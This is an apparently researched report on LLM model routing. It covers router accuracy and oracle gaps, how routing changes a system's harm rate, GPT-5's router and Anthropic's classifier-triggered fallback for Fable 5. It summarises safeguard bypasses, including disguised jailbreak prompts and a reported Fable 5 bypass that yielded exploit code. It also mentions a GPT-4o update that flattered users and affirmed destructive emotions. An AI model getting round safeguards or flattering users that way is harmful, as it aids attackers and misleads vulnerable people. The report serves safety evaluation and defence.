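Lu and colleagues gave eight routers over ten times as much data and a larger text encoder, and adjusted the encoder's weights for routing. Accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average, leaving the routers about 13 points below the oracle. The simple lookup method, with the extra data and larger encoder but no weight adjustment, matched the eight routers' average accuracy. The researchers suggest letting routers see part of a model's attempt before deciding, which would make them more like cascades.

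Even among newer models, the best single model falls short of an oracle that picks the best model for each question, but a fixed table that assigns one model to each type of task may close much of the gap. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. The best single model, Opus 5, got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274. Assigning one model to each of seven types of task, such as coding or tool use, recovered 21 of the 29 questions between them. Splitting the types by language recovered two more, which left only six for a router that looks at individual questions.

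Lee's table recovered 72% of the gap, whereas using the best model for each dataset recovered only 22% in LLMRouterBench. Part of the difference is probably the winner's curse, because Lee picked the best of 14 models for each task type on the same 42 questions used for the score. The questions for each type also came from a single source, so the table may have matched models to the quirks of a dataset rather than to a kind of work.

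Lee's repeat run also suggests how small a difference these tests can detect. With identical settings, 5.37% of the individual results changed between the runs. Opus 5 scored 249 on one run and 252 on the other, and under the stricter rule it led the next model by only one question. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring the same data, five different models came first. A router that beats "the best single model" by a point in a test of this size may win only because of the scoring rule.

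### What a request can reveal

A large oracle gap shows that the pool often contains a correct answer that the best single model misses. A router has to find it before any model has answered, and the request may hold no clue about where to look. Shihab and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

- **Oracle opportunity** is the chance that at least one model is right, minus the accuracy of the best single model. It is the oracle gap for the whole population of requests, which a test can only estimate.
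- **Signal-restricted opportunity** is the most that any router could gain from the information it has before choosing. If that information is *Z* and the best single model's accuracy is *p*\*, it equals E[maxₘ P(*m* is right | *Z*)] − *p*\*.
- **Realised gain** is what a trained router adds on new requests. It can be negative.

The realised gain cannot exceed the signal-restricted opportunity, and that cannot exceed the oracle opportunity. In an invented example of how far apart they can be, half of a firm's requests are about code and half are about law. Model A is right on 90% of the code requests and 60% of the legal ones, and model B is right on 70% and 80%. Either model alone is right 75% of the time.

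If the models' mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 97% of the code requests and 92% of the legal ones. The oracle therefore scores 94.5%, and the gap is 19.5 points. If a router is given only the subject, its best policy is to send code to A and law to B, which scores 85%, a gain of 10 points. A trained router that misidentifies the subject one time in five scores 81%, a gain of 6 points. Better training could recover the 4 points lost to those errors, but the router would need more information to gain any of the remaining 9.5.

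For ordinary text, nobody can usually calculate the best score a router could get from the request alone, because that would require knowing the best possible use of every detail in the request. A low score may therefore reflect a poor method or a lack of useful clues, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Shihab and colleagues measured the other two quantities using eight open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Gaps and gains below are in percentage points.

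| Test | Questions | Best single model | Oracle | Oracle gap | Corrected 95% interval | Best router's gain | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 1.4 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 2.6 | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
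| MMLU (57 subjects) | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 2.3 | 7.6% |

The best router that used only the prompt was a fine-tuned text encoder that estimated each model's chance of success. It closed 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap, or three to eight extra correct answers per test.

The corrected intervals account for the fact that the researchers picked the best single model on the same questions. A conventional interval for the ARC-Challenge gap runs from 6.6 to 13.6 points, but it treats that model as if they had chosen it before the test. The chosen model's score tends to be inflated (the winner's curse), so the measured gap is too small on average. The conventional interval also ignores the uncertainty over which model is best.

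To correct for this, Shihab and colleagues calculate one interval for the oracle's accuracy and one for each of the eight models. They make the intervals wide enough that, at least 95% of the time, all nine contain the true accuracy. The lower limit for the gap is the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit among the models. This lower limit is above zero on all four tests, although the true gap on ARC-Challenge could be less than two points.

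They applied a similar correction to a set of eleven options: the eight single models and three routers, including the strongest. On every test, the interval for the best option's gain over the best single model had a lower limit of zero and an upper limit between 12.2 and 20.9 points. The researchers conclude that strong routers beat the best fixed model, but their own stricter analysis neither establishes this nor rules out a substantial gain.

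Even a corrected interval does not distinguish answers a model knows from lucky guesses. Three of the four tests have four answer choices per question. If eight models guessed independently, each would score 25%, but at least one would be right 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90% of the time. The oracle gap would be 65 points, and no router could close any of it. Real models know many of the answers and often make the same mistakes, so guessing explains only part of the measured gaps. Guessing is less likely to succeed on GSM8K, where models have to produce a number, and the gap there was still 20 points.

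Luck also affects the results when a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of being right. If their answers are independent, at least one is right 65.1% of the time, but a router that must commit to one model is right only 10% of the time on average, whichever model it picks.

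Chen used 11 open models and 30 recorded answers to each question, and found that this kind of luck added 0.4 points to the oracle's score on GSM8K, 3.5 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 5.1 on a set of graduate-level science questions. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with the majority result of ten, about 93% of the gap remained, so lucky runs explain a small part of the gap in these tests.

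The gap between the best single model and the best choice for each question can almost disappear when the models are strong enough for the test. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) repeated the competition mathematics test with three models, including two reasoning models that scored about 96%. The better of the two scored 96.13%, and choosing the best model for each question raised this to 97.40%. An oracle built from one recorded answer per model would have scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answers the benchmark kept. Asking the best model three times was as likely to produce at least one correct answer as asking each of the three models once.

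### The Capability Frontier and what it would take to reach it

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, are more hopeful about combining models. Most of them work at Martian, which develops model routers. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks and estimated what an oracle could achieve. Their main oracle has each model's true success rate on each question and must commit to one model, so it gets no credit for lucky answers.

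This oracle made 54% fewer errors on average than the best model on each benchmark. At a different setting, where it only had to match that model's accuracy, it cost 85% less. A router could not achieve both reductions in full at once, because each requires giving up some of the other.

The 54% is the average of the percentage reductions in errors on 16 benchmarks, which gives great weight to benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. On one set of Python problems, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, so errors fell by 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, but errors fell by only 14%. Average accuracy across the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, and the reduction in errors calculated from those averages is 36%.

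The true success rates also have to be estimated, and picking the highest of several noisy averages brings back the winner's curse. Fowler and colleagues therefore studied how the oracle's score fell as they used more answers per question, and extrapolated. Their simulations suggest that the decline becomes predictable only at around 50 answers per question. They had ten, so they used a more flexible curve and compared the results with a second statistical model, but they acknowledge that the extrapolation is uncertain.

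The larger figure in the paper's title, 82%, comes from a different method, in which all 21 models answer every question ten times and a perfect judge picks a correct answer if there is one. The average cost rises from 17 cents to $9.34, even though the judge is free. Fowler and colleagues state that the frontier is not a way to deploy models.

A real router could achieve the 54% only if the wording of a request revealed which model was most likely to succeed. The router would also have to learn this from graded examples for every model in the pool, and relearn it when a provider changed a model. Fowler and colleagues compare the oracle with the best model on each benchmark, so knowing that a question is about medicine or Python gains little. Most of the improvement has to come from telling apart questions within a benchmark, which is where existing routers are weakest. If a router recovered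 the same share of the gap as in Shihab and colleagues' tests, the 6.4-point rise in accuracy would shrink to between 0.5 and 0.9 points, though this is only a rough guide because the models and benchmarks differ.

The operator's requests would also have to resemble the training examples. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that, when cost was ignored, none of the routers tested beat the best single model on requests from outside the training distribution. In Fowler and colleagues' simulations, the oracle's advantage was smallest when all requests concerned one topic and grew as the mix of topics became more even. A company whose assistant handles only refunds may therefore gain little accuracy from routing.

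The 85% saving requires an easier prediction, because the router only has to find a cheap model that is good enough, and several may qualify. It still has to recognise requests that no cheap model can handle well enough, and the savings must exceed the cost of running the router and losing cached text. Existing results are more encouraging for savings than for accuracy. The best router in LLMRouterBench saved 31.7% while matching GPT-5. With Lee's final table, which included some adjustments for cost, the router got 17 more questions right than Opus 5 and cost $3.33 per run instead of $7.69, a saving of 57%. In both cases the researchers chose the best arrangement using the same results they scored it on, so an operator should expect to save less on new requests.

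## Why testing the models does not settle the safety of the routed system

Developers usually test safety one model at a time. They send a model a set of harmful requests and count how often it gives a harmful answer, which is its harm rate. In a routed system, the harm rate also depends on which model each harmful request reaches:

*H* = Σₘ *s*ₘ*h*ₘ.

Here *s*ₘ is the share of harmful requests that the router sends to model *m*, and *h*ₘ is that model's harm rate on the requests it receives.

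Suppose the strong model gives a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests and the weak model to 30%. Ordinary traffic splits evenly between them, so the operator expects a harm rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%. But if 90% of harmful requests look simple and the router sends them to the weak model, the true rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%, even though the tests of both models were accurate.

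The operator would not see the problem in its traffic figures. If one request in a thousand is harmful, sending all the harmful requests to the weak model changes the overall split of traffic between the models by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Knowing each model's share of requests is still not enough, because a model's harm rate on the requests routed to it may differ from its average. Suppose that 75 of 100 harmful requests are plainly worded and 25 are ambiguous. The weak model fails on 20% of the plain requests and 60% of the ambiguous ones, which averages 30%. The strong model fails on none of the plain requests and 8% of the ambiguous ones, which averages 2%. A router that sends the plain requests to the weak model and the ambiguous ones to the strong model has a harm rate of 17%. A router that sends the weak model all the ambiguous requests and 50 of the plain ones has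 a harm rate of 25%. Both routers send 75% of harmful requests to the weak model, so weighting each model's average harm rate by its share would give 23% for either router.

### Where routers send harmful requests

*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, published in April 2025, measured where five routers sent harmful prompts. Three were RouteLLM designs, and two were commercial routers from Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

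The researchers tested whether routers respond to a request's difficulty or to its category. Standard benchmarks contain too few easy questions to tell, so they collected requests that the weak model could answer as well as the strong one. These included 540 easy LeetCode programming problems, 50 beginners' programming exercises, 50 single-operation arithmetic problems and 100 human-checked translation requests. A router that judged difficulty well would send nearly all of these requests to the weak model. They also added 50 harmful prompts and 200 prompts containing personal information.

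The table gives the percentage of each set that went to the strong model.

| Router | Simple code | Easy LeetCode | Simple sums | Translation | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| BERT classifier | 100 | 100 | 98 | 93.8 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 48 |
| Random choice | 57 | 51 | 50 | 48.9 | 50 |
| Amazon Bedrock, two Llama 3 models | 32 | 24 | 70 | 65.3 | 69.3 |
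| Amazon Bedrock, two Claude models | 30 | 7 | 64 | 79.5 | 10 |

The open routers sent at least 92% of the easy code, arithmetic and translation requests to the strong model. Poor calibration may explain part of this, since the researchers kept the default threshold throughout. But at the same threshold the matrix factorization router sent 96% of the harmful prompts to the weak model, so it was clearly distinguishing between kinds of request. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions sent to the strong model from 100% to zero, which suggests those questions all had similar scores. Adding mathematical or coding keywords to requests about writing, science and role play changed the route 98% of the time on average.

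Routing by category matters for safety because harmful requests can form their own category, and the router may then send nearly all of them to the same model. The weak model here, Mistral 7B, gave a harmful answer to every harmful prompt, according to a language model acting as judge. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave none when the prompts were plainly worded. With these results, the formula gives a harm rate of 96% for the matrix factorization router, 92% for BERT and 52% for the fine-tuned Llama 3, compared with 50% for random choice and zero for GPT-4o alone. When the researchers disguised the prompts with the more effective of two techniques, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 60% of them, so better routing would have helped less.

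Fifty prompts allow only rough estimates. The matrix factorization router's 4% is two prompts, and the true share could be from about 0.5% to 14%. For the fine-tuned Llama 3, the range is about 34% to 63%, so its choices may have been no different from chance. The 69.3% for Amazon's Llama router is not a possible share of 50 prompts, so it must come from a different count. For Amazon's two pairs of models, the researchers measured only where prompts were sent, not the resulting harm. Sending 90% of harmful prompts to the cheaper Claude model does little damage if that model refuses them. The researchers found nothing worrying in the routing of prompts with personal information, which split about evenly.

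The researchers suspect that the training data caused the pattern, but their evidence is mixed. Of 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in the training data. Elsewhere, though, the paper describes the training data for harmful prompts as mostly favouring the strong model. The way people vote is another possible cause. Someone who makes a harmful request and gets one answer and one refusal may well prefer the answer. If both models refuse, the strong one has no advantage worth paying for. A router trained on such votes could learn to send harmful requests to the weak model.

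These models are old, and Mistral 7B, released in 2023, is an extreme example of a weak model with few safeguards. A small model from 2026 would probably refuse far more often, which would lower the harm rate even if the router sent each question to the same place. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models. Zhang and colleagues included plainly harmful questions in their January 2026 tests of similar open routers, but they were studying deliberate attacks.

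### GPT-5's router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the release, lists the router's signals as the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, such as a request to "think hard about this". The list does not include risk, although the type of conversation may have partly reflected it.

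OpenAI continuously trained the router on data from ChatGPT use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over. More models than the main pair could therefore answer a ChatGPT user, and the rule for choosing among them kept changing.

The card focuses on the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and the fast model, gpt-5-main, with results for other models in an appendix. OpenAI did not repeat the safety tests for gpt-5-thinking-pro, which runs the reasoning model with extra parallel computing, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good guide. In one test, OpenAI added known jailbreaks to prompts that the models should not comply with. The first two columns of figures below show failure rates calculated from the card's results. The last two apply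 the formula to two invented splits, assuming that the router does not favour either model for the harder prompts within a category.

| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | System, if 10% go to gpt-5-main | System, if 90% go to gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
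| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

These failure rates come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers in everyday use. But the route could matter a great deal. On the crime prompts, the fast model failed 13 times as often as the reasoning model, and the system's rate could be anywhere between the two.

The card's main safety evaluations report results for each model but not which model the router would have chosen. Much of the external testing also targeted one named model. For example, 25 specialists with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement compared gpt-5-thinking with OpenAI's earlier o3 model on the planning of violent attacks. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer in 65% of comparisons. Someone asking ChatGPT the same questions might have received an answer from gpt-5-main, which was not part of that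 comparison.

OpenAI also tested the finished product end to end, presumably with the router running. Without knowing which model handled each request, nobody can tell whether a good result came from safe models or from a favourable split of requests between them, and the next update may change that split. Testing a whole system can still reveal problems that tests of a model miss. Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt-injection weaknesses in ChatGPT's defences and its connections to other services. They reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable, and OpenAI updated its safeguards before release.

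Sending every harmful request to the most capable model may not be safest, because the formula counts all harmful answers equally, and a capable model's rare failure may give an attacker much more help. In the invented case with harm rates of 2% and 30%, the two models would do the same expected damage if a harmful answer from the strong model were 15 times as bad as one from the weak model. OpenAI applied extra biological and chemical safeguards to gpt-5-thinking as a precaution against this kind of risk. A more expensive model is not always more capable. In simulated attacks on computer networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did better than gpt-5-thinking, though neither came close to OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

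Soon after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its router, the "autoswitcher", had broken for part of a day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). His statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 August, also announced changes to the router's decision boundary, which determines which requests go to which model. OpenAI had published the system card only the day before, so any measurements for the release of the share of requests sent to each model would have been out of date almost immediately.

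Altman was talking about the quality of answers, and there seem to be no figures on how the router's failure affected safety. If every request went to gpt-5-main while the router was down, the failure rate on the crime prompts in the table would have been 6.6%, however well the router normally handled them.

Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model and disliked having so little control. In response, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for paying users, which changed the set of available models within days of the release. GPT-4o had done worse than gpt-5-main on OpenAI's safety test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The card gives scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, where lower is better.

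### How ChatGPT selects models now

OpenAI has since withdrawn most of this automatic switching. Within days of the launch, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for users on the Free and inexpensive Go plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The router had increased the use of reasoning from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

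Paying users kept the automatic option for longer, but by March 2026 they had to turn it on in a configuration menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that the automatic option was ending for the Plus and Pro plans.

Most paying users now choose how much thinking the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists four levels that use GPT-6 Sol, from Instant to Extra High, and a Pro level that uses GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, according to the October entries in the *ChatGPT release notes*.

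Some automatic choices remain:

- On the Business plan, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the user has Instant selected, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.
- For Enterprise and Edu customers, Instant no longer moves up to a higher thinking level by itself, except possibly in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* adds that older models may still route requests for safety or personal finance features.
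- Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance move automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking.
- On Plus and Pro, ChatGPT can still switch for safety purposes.

Using one model at several thinking levels narrows the safety question but does not remove it. According to the GPT-5 card, reasoning helps models follow safety policies and resist attempts to get around them. The same model may therefore have a higher harm rate at Instant than at Extra High, so each level needs its own test. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes an effort to make tone and behaviour more consistent between levels, but a consistent tone is not evidence of equal safety.

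Judging by OpenAI's figures for factual errors, the gap between models can be modest. On financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with at least one error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who got Luna instead of Sol would therefore see about 38 faulty responses for every 32 from Sol, or about a fifth more. By contrast, the choice between GPT-5's two main models changed the failure rate on the crime prompts by a factor of 13.

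### What a release test should add

Developers can measure what share of harmful requests the router sends to each model with little computation, because no model has to answer. They should use the router's release settings and report the shares separately for each type of harm and each language. The test should also cover requests that arrive late in a conversation, after a user has reached a limit, or while the router is out of service. The margin of error for a share is at most about three percentage points either way with 1,000 prompts, but can be about 14 with 50.

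A developer who keeps every model's graded answers to the same prompts can go further and calculate the harm rate of any router that picks one model per request. Let *f*(*i*, *m*) be 1 if model *m* gives a harmful answer to prompt *i*, and 0 if it does not. If the router sends prompt *i* to model *r*(*i*), the system's harm rate on *N* prompts is

*H* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*(*i*, *r*(*i*)).

This calculation uses each model's grades only on the prompts it would receive. It gives the correct 17% and 25% for the two routers in the earlier example, where average harm rates gave 23% for both. After changing the router, the developer only has to run the prompts through it again and look up the stored grades for the new choices.

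Stored answers cannot reveal faults in the rest of the product, so the developer also needs end-to-end tests. Testers should use the finished product as a customer would, with its classifiers, tools and usage limits in place, and record which model gave each answer. Suppose 300 harmful requests produce no harmful answers. By a standard statistical rule, the system's true harm rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. But if only 30 of those requests reached the strong model, that model's harm rate could still be as high as 3/30, or 10%. The 1% limit would therefore no longer hold if an update sent the strong model more harmful requests.

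Test prompts may also differ from what people send in practice. Developers can check this by grading a sample of the real conversations that each model handles. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI did something similar for deception, running an automatic monitor on a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT's traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a nearly final version of gpt-5-thinking. On an internal set of examples, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations.

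A model's failure rate in live use depends partly on which requests the router sends it. If one model receives most of the difficult conversations, it will look worse than the others even if it is the safest. The rate still measures how that model performs on the requests it receives, but comparing models requires giving them the same requests.

Developers should repeat the tests whenever they change the router's weights, its threshold or the models it can choose. In the invented case, if a developer changed the threshold to save money and the weak model's share of harmful requests rose from 90% to 95%, the harm rate would rise from 27.2% to 28.6%, even though neither model had changed. A continuously trained router like GPT-5's has no obvious moment for a retest, so its developer would need to test on a schedule, such as daily, with an alarm if the share of harmful requests sent to each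 model moves too far. Developers should also renew the test prompts, because Bhatti and Vaddina found that evaluations of safety routing can fail under distribution shift.

### Holding every model to the same standard

A developer could avoid much of this work by holding every model the router can reach to the same safety standard. The system's harm rate is a weighted average of the models' rates, so if no model exceeds 3% on any kind of harmful request, the system cannot exceed 3% either. A broken router, a badly set threshold or a user who manipulates the route could still make answers worse or more expensive, but could not push the harm rate above that limit.

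The guarantee holds only if each model's harm rate is limited for every kind of request. Most tests limit only the average, and a router can send a model more of the requests it handles worst. Suppose two models each have an average harm rate of 5%. The weak model fails only in one language, which accounts for 10% of the harmful requests, and the strong model fails only in other languages. If the router sends that one language to the weak model and everything else to the strong model, the system has every failure of both models. Its harm rate is 10%, twice that of either model.

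If *k* models each have an average harm rate of at most τ, the system's harm rate can be as high as *k*τ. With 28 models, as in Microsoft's router, a limit of 1% per model guarantees only that the system's rate is at most 28%. A real router is very unlikely to come near that figure, because models tend to fail on many of the same prompts. Still, the developer needs results for each type of request to rule out a system rate that exceeds 1% by a smaller amount.

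The standard also has to be the same for every model. The GPT-5 card compares each model with the one it replaced, gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. On the crime prompts, gpt-5-main produced an acceptable answer 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.7%, so OpenAI described the two as close to parity. That comparison can reveal a decline from one version to the next, but it does not establish that gpt-5-main is safe enough to receive a request that gpt-5-thinking, which scored 99.5% on the same prompts, might otherwise have handled.

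Testing every model to the same standard can still miss failures that arise when models share a conversation. A model that takes over partway through receives the previous model's answers, including text it might have refused to write itself. Tests that start each model with an empty conversation cannot show how it will respond to that text. An operator also may not know every model it needs to test, because a provider can update a model without notice or the system can switch to another model when it reaches a usage limit.

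Finally, the cheapest models may not be able to meet the standard, and operators often use a router so that they can use those models. If an operator keeps a model that falls short and relies on the router to send harmful requests elsewhere, the system's safety again depends on the router.

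## Moving flagged requests to another model for safety

Some developers use routing as a safeguard by sending a different model any request that a safety classifier flags. A developer who relies on this fallback has accepted that at least one of its models should not handle certain requests, so the system's safety depends on how well the classifier recognises them.

### A more careful model or a less capable one

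OpenAI began testing safety routing in ChatGPT in September 2025. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system could send the message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system chose a model separately for each message, so the user's usual model could answer the next one.

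Earlier models had sometimes handled such conversations badly. The Decoder recounts that an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 made it more flattering and led it to affirm destructive emotions, and that OpenAI withdrew the update. The replacement model is meant to respond harmfully less often in sensitive conversations than the model the user chose. An operator with many models could also try to pick the safest one for each request.

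In February 2026, OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex. It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its rules for managing severe risks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks.

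Anthropic adopted a similar design when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially offered only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. To make Fable 5 available to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that flagged certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Those requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

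A less capable model is not necessarily more cautious. Anthropic reports that one of its external partners found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests more robust than those of Opus 4.8. Opus might therefore comply with a request that the classifier diverted from Fable. A test that only counts harmful answers would record Opus's compliance as a failure of the safeguard.

### Why a weaker answer can reduce risk

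The case for switching to a less capable model rests on uplift, the help towards causing serious harm that a person could not get elsewhere. Suppose someone planning a cyberattack has a 12% chance of success with Opus 4.8 and a 40% chance with an unprotected Fable 5. If the classifier catches 95% of such attempts and Opus complies every time, the average chance of success is

0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 40% = 13.4%.

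Moving the flagged requests to Opus removes nearly all of the extra danger from Fable, even though Opus refused none of them. Refusing them outright would achieve no more, because anyone can use Opus directly and the attacker already has the 12%. The numbers are invented, and a real attack involves many requests, but the reasoning holds as long as the fallback model adds little to what is already available.

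Anthropic's evidence for a gap is strongest in biology. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that Opus 5 lacks the same level of ability.

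The safety benefit of moving a flagged cybersecurity request to another model depends on how the two models' capabilities compare. In a June 2026 incident, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for all users from 12 June until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get from other models, and switching those requests to Opus would have done little to limit them.

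The fallback model has to be weaker in the dangerous subject. A lower general ranking does not guarantee that, as gpt-5-thinking-mini's results in simulated network attacks showed. Blocking a given task also protects less as freely available models improve, and a developer's mid-range models may eventually become too capable to serve as the fallback.

Fallback also makes false alarms less costly, which lets a developer set a stricter classifier. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *B* the damage that a switch would prevent and *C* the cost of switching a harmless request. Switching is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

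*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a harmful answer does $1,000 of damage on average, refusing a harmless request costs the user $1 in lost time, and giving a weaker answer costs 20 cents. Refusing makes sense when the probability of harm is above 0.1%, and falling back to a weaker model makes sense above 0.02%. The developer can therefore reroute requests at one-fifth the probability of harm that would justify refusing them. Anthropic made a similar argument at launch, describing an answer from Opus as a far better experience than a refusal.

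### Anthropic's switching scheme

Anthropic has revised the scheme several times since June. The current version covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the last released on 9 November 2026, and parts of it also apply to the Opus models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explain that the fallback depends on both the model and the subject.

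| Subject of the flagged request | From any Fable model | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

Dual-use work in biology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, includes virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable. The restricted work on language models is narrower and includes the infrastructure for training across many machines and the design of AI chips. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are a concern because a competitor could train its own model on the text. At launch, requests flagged as such attempts went to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic now refuses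 them, probably because Opus's reasoning is useful to a competitor too.

The table reflects Anthropic's judgement of each model's abilities. Opus 5 can replace Fable on biology questions because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable of long, novel research. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable's, and its flagged requests go to Opus 5.

The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads: the assistant's memory of the user, files, web search results and material from connected services. Content that the user did not type can therefore trigger a switch. A teacher who asks for a summary of a folder of course materials might lose access to Fable because one document, which the teacher never opened, covers toxicology. The author of a web page or shared file can also affect which model someone else gets, even by accident.

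When a classifier flags a request in Claude's apps, the software runs it on a fallback model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The fallback model has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

After a switch, the model menu stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation. The user can select Fable again, but another switch may follow if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

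#### Software built on Claude

Automatic switching is off by default for developers who call the models from their own software. A flagged request instead returns a refusal that names the category of concern, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a monitoring system that only looks for errors will miss the refusal, because it arrives with an HTTP success code. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and tells developers to treat refusals as a normal kind of response.

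A developer can request fallback with each call, using either Anthropic's recommended model for the category or a list of up to three models. The response includes the name of the model that answered. For about an hour after a fallback, messages in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. Even a harmless follow-up question can therefore get a weaker answer. These later responses don't include the marker that shows where a switch occurred, but the usage record still identifies the model.

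Two models can each write part of the same answer. If software displays the text as Fable writes it and the request is flagged partway through, the fallback model, Opus, continues from Fable's unfinished text. If the software waits for a complete answer, Opus starts afresh. Developers therefore need to test how Opus continues Fable's text as well as how it answers on its own.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that when a project uses several agents, only the agent whose request was flagged moves to the fallback model, Opus, while the others stay on Fable. They also warn that usage statistics will be wrong if a company records the model it requested instead of the one that answered. A company comparing Fable with a competitor could make the same mistake and credit Fable with answers from Opus.

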